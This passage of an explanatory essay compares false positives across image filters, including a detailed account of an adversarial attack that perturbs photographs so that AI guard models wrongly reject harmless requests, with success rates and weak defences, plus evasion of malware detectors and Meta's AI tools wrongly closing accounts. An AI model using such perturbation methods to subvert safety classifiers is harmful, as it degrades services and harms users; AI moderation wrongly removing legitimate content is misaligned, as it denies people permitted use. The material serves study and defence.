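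Din and colleagues accept that a skilled attacker might fool several models, but argue that it is still worth making evasion harder and riskier. An ad network would have to alter its clients' ads, check that they still looked right, and repeat the work after each update. It would also risk its reputation if customers noticed the alterations or news spread that it was targeting people who had chosen to block ads.

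This argument is weaker when one pattern works everywhere. The mask that hid ads from the page-based detector was a 20 KB file that any publisher could copy. Concern for its reputation may not deter a large company either, since Facebook kept changing its code despite years of news coverage.

A blocker doesn't have to catch every ad to be useful. Suppose a user encounters 10 ads and 190 other images, and the blocker normally removes nine of the ads. If ad networks successfully disguise 30% of all ads, it will remove about six. The user will then see about four ads, compared with one before the attack and 10 without a blocker. If the blocker also wrongly removes 1% of the other images, its precision will fall from about 83% to 77%, because it removes fewer ads and just as much ordinary content.

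Wrongful removal differs from a missed ad because the blocker itself causes the harm. A missed ad leaves the user seeing what everyone without a blocker sees. If an attacker uses the blocker to hide a correction or a rival's listing, the user loses content they would otherwise have seen, and the person who posted it never agreed to that risk. Removing nine ads out of ten doesn't compensate that person. A developer can reasonably accept some evasion, but has much less excuse for letting one person's picture affect whether another person's post appears, since judging the posts separately would prevent it.

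## The same false alarms in other image filters

Other image filters make the same two errors as a visual ad-blocker, either by accident or because someone has altered a picture. The filters differ in how much harm a false positive does and who can undo it.

| Filter | Result of a false positive | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Visual ad-blocker | Content disappears from one person's screen | The user |
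| Guard model for an AI service | The service rejects a request | The service |
| Antivirus software | A harmless program won't run | The user or an administrator |
| Scam filter in a browser | A warning interrupts a page | The user |
| Moderation on a social network | A post disappears for everyone, or an account closes | The platform |

The relative harm of the two errors also differs between filters. A missed ad does little harm, so an ad-blocker can use a high confidence threshold. A company that screens requests to an AI service may consider missing a harmful request much worse than rejecting a harmless one. If it considers the miss 20 times as bad, it should reject any request with more than about a 5% chance of being harmful, and it will reject many harmless ones. But if closing an innocent person's account is 50 times as bad as leaving a guilty person's open, the platform should be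 at least 98% sure.

### Photographs that guard models reject

A guard model screens each request to an AI service before the main model receives it. It checks the image and text together and labels the request safe or unsafe, usually with a category such as "violent crimes". If the label is "unsafe", the user gets an error message instead of an answer.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes guard models reject harmless requests, whereas most attacks try to get harmful requests past them. The attacker slightly alters ordinary photographs of landscapes, pets or household objects and posts them where other people will download them. The guard model then rejects harmless requests that include these photographs. The attacker might be a rival company that wants the service to seem unreliable.

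This attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, much as a publisher attacking a page-based ad-blocker doesn't know which ads will appear. The researchers therefore made each photograph resemble, to the guard model, a wide variety of unsafe images, so that the picture alone would usually cause a rejection.

The researchers tested four openly available guard models on two sets of 100 everyday photographs from TextVQA and VQAv2, two collections for testing how well models answer questions about images. Another AI model wrote ten realistic requests for each photograph. For a picture of a small teal van, one request was to repaint the van red and another was to guess the country from its number plate. The researchers had used none of these requests to prepare the attack.

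The table gives the share of requests each guard rejected when colour values in the photograph changed by at most 8 or 16 of 255 brightness steps.

| Guard model | TextVQA, 8 steps | VQAv2, 8 steps | TextVQA, 16 steps | VQAv2, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4% | 80.5% | 82.8% | 84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 77.5% | 74.0% | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen-Guard | 80.6% | 78.4% | 85.9% | 83.2% |
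| ShieldVLM | 70.4% | 72.8% | 75.6% | 77.2% |

At the larger cap, the guards rejected between 75.6% and 85.9% of the requests. The paper's abstract gives a single figure of 84%, which matches the result for Llama Guard 3 Vision on one of the two photo sets. Halving the cap lowered the rates by only about 2 to 5 percentage points. Three older attacks that the researchers adapted for comparison caused 45% to 69% of requests to be rejected at the larger cap, so the weakness doesn't depend on one method.

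The text made little difference. When given the altered photographs without text, Llama Guard 3 Vision still rejected 75% of one set and 78% of the other.

The researchers could also choose the reason for the rejection. When they aimed for "violent crimes", Llama Guard 3 Vision gave harmless photographs that label in 80.6% of cases, and when they aimed for "sex-related crimes", it did so in 79.8%. The rates for LLaVA-Guard's violence and sexual content categories were about 77%. A false label like this could harm the user more than a lost answer, because, as Shi and colleagues suggest, a service might take further action against them. Someone who kept trying to edit the same holiday photograph could build up a record of apparently violent requests. The researchers didn't test this on a real service.

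### What the guard-model study leaves out

The attackers in this study had the guard's weights. Photographs altered to fool one guard fooled another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, so an attacker would need to know which guard a service uses, and its weights would have to be public. Shi and colleagues point out that a rival company might prefer this low transfer rate, because the photographs wouldn't disrupt its own service. The rate may partly reflect their method, which tailored each photograph to a single guard. Attacks on ordinary vision-language models have transferred much better when they targeted several public models at once, which the researchers didn't try.

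The changes were also larger than the 2 to 4 brightness steps that defeated single-frame ad classifiers in 2019. Shi and colleagues call the changes imperceptible, but they base this on sample pictures and a computed similarity score, not on a test with human viewers. A faint pattern may matter less here than for an advertiser, because someone who downloads a stranger's photograph has no original to compare it with.

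The researchers also tested whether compressing or blurring the photographs would stop the attack. They used Llama Guard 3 Vision, one photo set and the smaller cap. JPEG compression lowered the rejection rate from 78.4% to 71.2%. One kind of blurring lowered it to 67.0%, and another, which averages neighbouring pixels, lowered it to 61.4%. These steps helped only a little, even though the researchers hadn't designed the photographs to survive them.

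The four guards rejected at most 0.4% of the realistic requests with unaltered photographs, but this figure doesn't show how often guard models reject harmless requests when nobody is attacking them. The researchers had used only photographs that Llama Guard 3 Vision classified as safe, and had replaced any request that caused a false alarm when paired with an unaltered photograph. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the attack, but it removed nearly all the ordinary errors in advance.

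*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism and reports some false alarms from its own tests. A guard called GuardReasoner-VL blocked 76% to 81% of harmless prompts that a benchmark's developers had chosen because they resemble harmful ones. The published figures imply that it also blocked about 11% to 14% of more ordinary harmless prompts. The researchers submitted the prompts as text or as pictures of text, so the rates are weak evidence about photographs. The researchers also don't expect other guards to have the same rates.

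Ordinary errors could still affect far more people than an attack. Suppose a service receives a million requests with images in a day, and 500 of them contain an altered photograph. If the attack succeeds 80% of the time, it causes 400 wrongful rejections. An ordinary false alarm rate of 1% would cause about 10,000. Shi and colleagues describe their attack as a form of denial of service, but it would have to spread very widely to make a service unavailable, which is what the term means. Even so, a person whose photograph keeps getting rejected is harmed, however low the service's average rejection rate is.

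### Harmless programs that antivirus software flags

Researchers have also deliberately caused false positives in malware detectors, which examine program files instead of pictures. For years, they had built tools that disguise malware by changing parts of a file that don't affect how the program runs. In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, Kozák and Jureček (2025) used seven of these tools for the opposite purpose, altering harmless programs from a clean copy of Windows 10 to make a detector label them as malware.

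The success rate varied from 16% to 98%, depending on the tool and the detector. Making a harmless program look like malware was easier than making malware look harmless in three of the eight combinations tested, and harder in the other five.

The highest rate came from altering the start of the file, which Windows keeps mainly for compatibility with MS-DOS. Kozák and Jureček cite earlier work showing that the detector, a neural network called MalConv, had learned to rely on this almost useless section. The copy of Sentinel had a similar weakness because it relied on page layout.

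Both detectors in the study were research models, and commercial antivirus products might do better. One of the original tools had hidden malware from the same two models in 74% and 98% of cases, but from commercial products in only 48%. Nobody has shown how often the reversed version would work on those products.

An altered copy of a program is also a different file from the original, so if a detector flags the copy, the company that makes the program may not notice unless many people download altered copies. Kozák and Jureček expect false alarms to cost software companies money and to make users trust antivirus products less, but they didn't measure either effect.

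One test put altered files into a detector's training data. With altered harmless programs in the training set, a detector tuned to flag 1% of harmless files caught 83.9% of malware. With the same proportion of altered malware instead, it caught 86.1%. The difference is small, but it suggests that developers who screen their training data only for disguised malware will miss altered harmless programs, which can weaken a detector at least as much.

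### False matches between image fingerprints

Some filters compare short strings computed from pictures, often called perceptual hashes or fingerprints, rather than judging what the pictures show. Ad-Highlighter does this with average hashing to find a logo, while these filters look for matches with banned images. A false positive occurs when two different pictures have the same fingerprint, which is called a collision.

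The best-known case is from August 2021, when Apple announced a plan to check photographs that people uploaded to its iCloud storage service against fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. Its system, NeuralHash, used a neural network to turn each photograph into a fingerprint of 96 ones and zeros. Apple had already included the network in its operating systems, and within two weeks of the announcement developers had extracted it and published a collision, in which a meaningless grey picture they had made had the same fingerprint as a photograph of a dog.

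Apple replied that this wasn't the final version and that it had planned for false matches. Apple could examine the pictures from an account only after about 30 matches. It would then run a second, secret fingerprint check and have a person look at the matches before reporting anyone.

The requirement for 30 matches protects well against accidental matches. Apple said it found three false matches in a test of 100 million ordinary photographs. At that rate, someone with 100,000 photographs would expect 0.003 false matches, and the chance of reaching 30 would be practically zero. But an attacker could send someone 30 prepared pictures. Apple relied on the secret second check and the human reviewer to catch this. The attacker would also have needed the fingerprint of an actual banned image to copy.

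Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, so nobody lost an account to a NeuralHash collision.

Fingerprint matching can also repeat a human mistake many times without any collision. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, examined the removal of a cartoon about police violence in Colombia. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to its collection of banned images, and its software then removed copies that other people had posted. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, but Meta left the cartoon in the collection until the case reached the Board.

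### Warnings about full-screen scams

Microsoft's Edge browser has a scareware blocker that works much like a visual ad-blocker. It looks for scam pages that fill the screen with a false virus warning and instructions to call a fake support line. According to Microsoft's *Protecting more Edge users with expanded Scareware blocker availability and real-time protection* (2025), a vision model on the user's own computer checks the pages, and Edge turns the blocker on by default on most Windows and Mac devices.

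When the model flags a page, Edge leaves full-screen mode, stops the sound and shows a warning with a small picture of the page. Microsoft says in its support guide that the user can then continue to the page or close it, and can report a safe page as a false positive. The warning would return on the next visit, so Make Tech Easier's *Microsoft Edge's Scareware Blocker is Now Enabled By Default* recommends adding a trusted website to the exceptions in Edge's settings. Employers can do the same for their internal websites.

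The user can get past a false alarm with little more than a click, but the website's owner may lose a visitor, because a scam warning is a good reason to leave. The model checks only pages that take over the whole screen, so most ordinary browsing can't trigger a false alarm.

A mistake could spread to other users through SmartScreen, the Microsoft service that blocks dangerous websites. When someone reports a scam, Microsoft passes the report to SmartScreen, and during the trial period each report protected another 50 people on average. In November 2025 Microsoft added a sensor that can alert SmartScreen as soon as the model flags a page, before anyone reports it. The sensor was off by default at first, but Microsoft planned to switch it on for everyone who uses SmartScreen. Microsoft says the alerts are meant to help confirm scams, so a single false alarm probably isn't enough to block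 a website everywhere.

Microsoft has a good reason to block scams quickly, and any check it adds to catch false alarms gives scammers more time. In one scam that posed as the police, 30% of the intended victims had seen the page before the first report arrived. When the same scam reappeared on another website, SmartScreen began blocking it after it had reached 5% of its intended victims.

Microsoft's announcement doesn't give a false positive rate, and nobody seems to have published an attack on this model. To get someone else's website flagged by altering pixels, an attacker would need to get a picture, such as an ad or an uploaded photograph, onto one of its full-screen pages. This would be another form of cross-boundary blocking, but the warning would cover the entire page.

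### Photographs and accounts that platforms remove by mistake

A social network can remove harmless pictures even when nobody is attacking it. In late 2026 the writer Jo Elvin noticed that views of her Instagram Stories, posts that disappear after a day, had fallen from at least 10,000 to about 800. *Instagram thinks I'm doing meth* (Elvin, 2026) describes how the AI help tool told her that Instagram had restricted her account because a Story from 30 July "promoted drug use". Elvin checked that day's Stories and found only a couple of pictures from the set of a television programme. She had to fill in an appeal before the tool would show her the offending post.

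An image filter probably flagged Elvin's pictures by mistake, although the only explanation she had came from a chatbot. The restriction had apparently been in place for some time before she found out. Her only obvious sign of it was a smaller audience, as it would be for someone whose post an ad-blocker had hidden.

In another case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The photographer appealed to Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body, in December 2025. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that the centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and that Meta did so in March 2026. The report doesn't say whether software or a person made the original decision.

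For many account closures, even the type of content that caused them is unknown. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on reports by The Canadian Press and CBC, describes how Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile and two Instagram accounts in September 2026. Meta told her that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules" but not which rule it had broken, and closed her appeal within minutes. A month later, Meta blocked the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, and then apologised. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports that such closures often affect queer and progressive accounts, and that critics accuse Meta of censorship.

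Some closures have nothing to do with pictures. In March 2026, Meta told Camille and Calvin Hanson, who teach English online to nearly a million followers, that it would delete their accounts for fraud. It rejected their appeal a week later. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report, a Meta spokesman said the company's new AI tools find 10% more violations than its staff and make 13% fewer mistakes, which would still be 87 mistakes for every 100 made by staff. He said older AI tools had closed all five accounts the newspaper asked about.

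*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) adds that people who appeal are often dealing with more AI. In June, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reported that the Oversight Board has "due process concerns" about Meta's account bans.

There is no sign that anyone used an altered image against any of these people. A victim of such an attack would probably get the same short notice and appeal form, and would have no way to tell the attack from an ordinary mistake.

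### How often platforms are wrong

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct in the first half of 2026, a measure Meta calls "enforcement precision". By that estimate, about one removal in 11 on Facebook and one in 12 or 13 on Instagram was a mistake.

Meta also gives a far better-sounding figure in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), where it reports wrongly removing less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. It says its rate of mistakes stayed about the same in the fourth quarter, except for a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives.

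The two figures are compatible because Meta removes only a small share of what people post, less than 1% in the third quarter of 2025 according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). If Meta removes 0.9% of posts and a tenth of those removals are mistakes, it wrongly removes 0.09% of all posts. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.09% of 200 billion is 180 million.

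These figures cover text and video as well as images, and they depend on Meta's own judgement of what counts as a mistake. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives people in the EU the right to appeal to a platform when it removes their content, closes their account or makes their posts less visible. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions and that platforms had reversed 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

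If the platform rejects an appeal, the user can take the dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre reviewed nearly 600 removals on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and disagreed with the platform in 52% of them. For removals under the rules on nudity and sexual activity, which are the most likely to involve pictures, it disagreed in 111 of 229 cases (48%).

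Meta's estimate of about 9%, the 30% reversed by platforms and the 52% overturned by the centre come from increasingly selective groups of cases. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and only the most determined go on to an outside body, so the 52% doesn't mean that platforms make mistakes in half of their removals. But many people with a good case never appeal, so the number of successful appeals understates the number of mistakes.

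Raising the threshold for removal would lead to fewer cases like the Czech photographer's, but platforms would also leave up more content that they should remove. Appeals Centre Europe also reviewed more than 2,100 complaints about content that platforms had left up, and it thought the platform was wrong in 63% of them.

Account closures are the hardest decisions to check. The centre received more than 5,000 requests about them that were within its remit, but it could review fewer than 150 because platforms usually didn't send the content that had led to the closure. It overturned 35% of the closures it reviewed. When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default, and it did this in more than 7,000 disputes of all kinds. These decisions don't show that the platform was wrong, and they aren't binding. Platforms don't consistently tell the centre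 whether they have carried them out.
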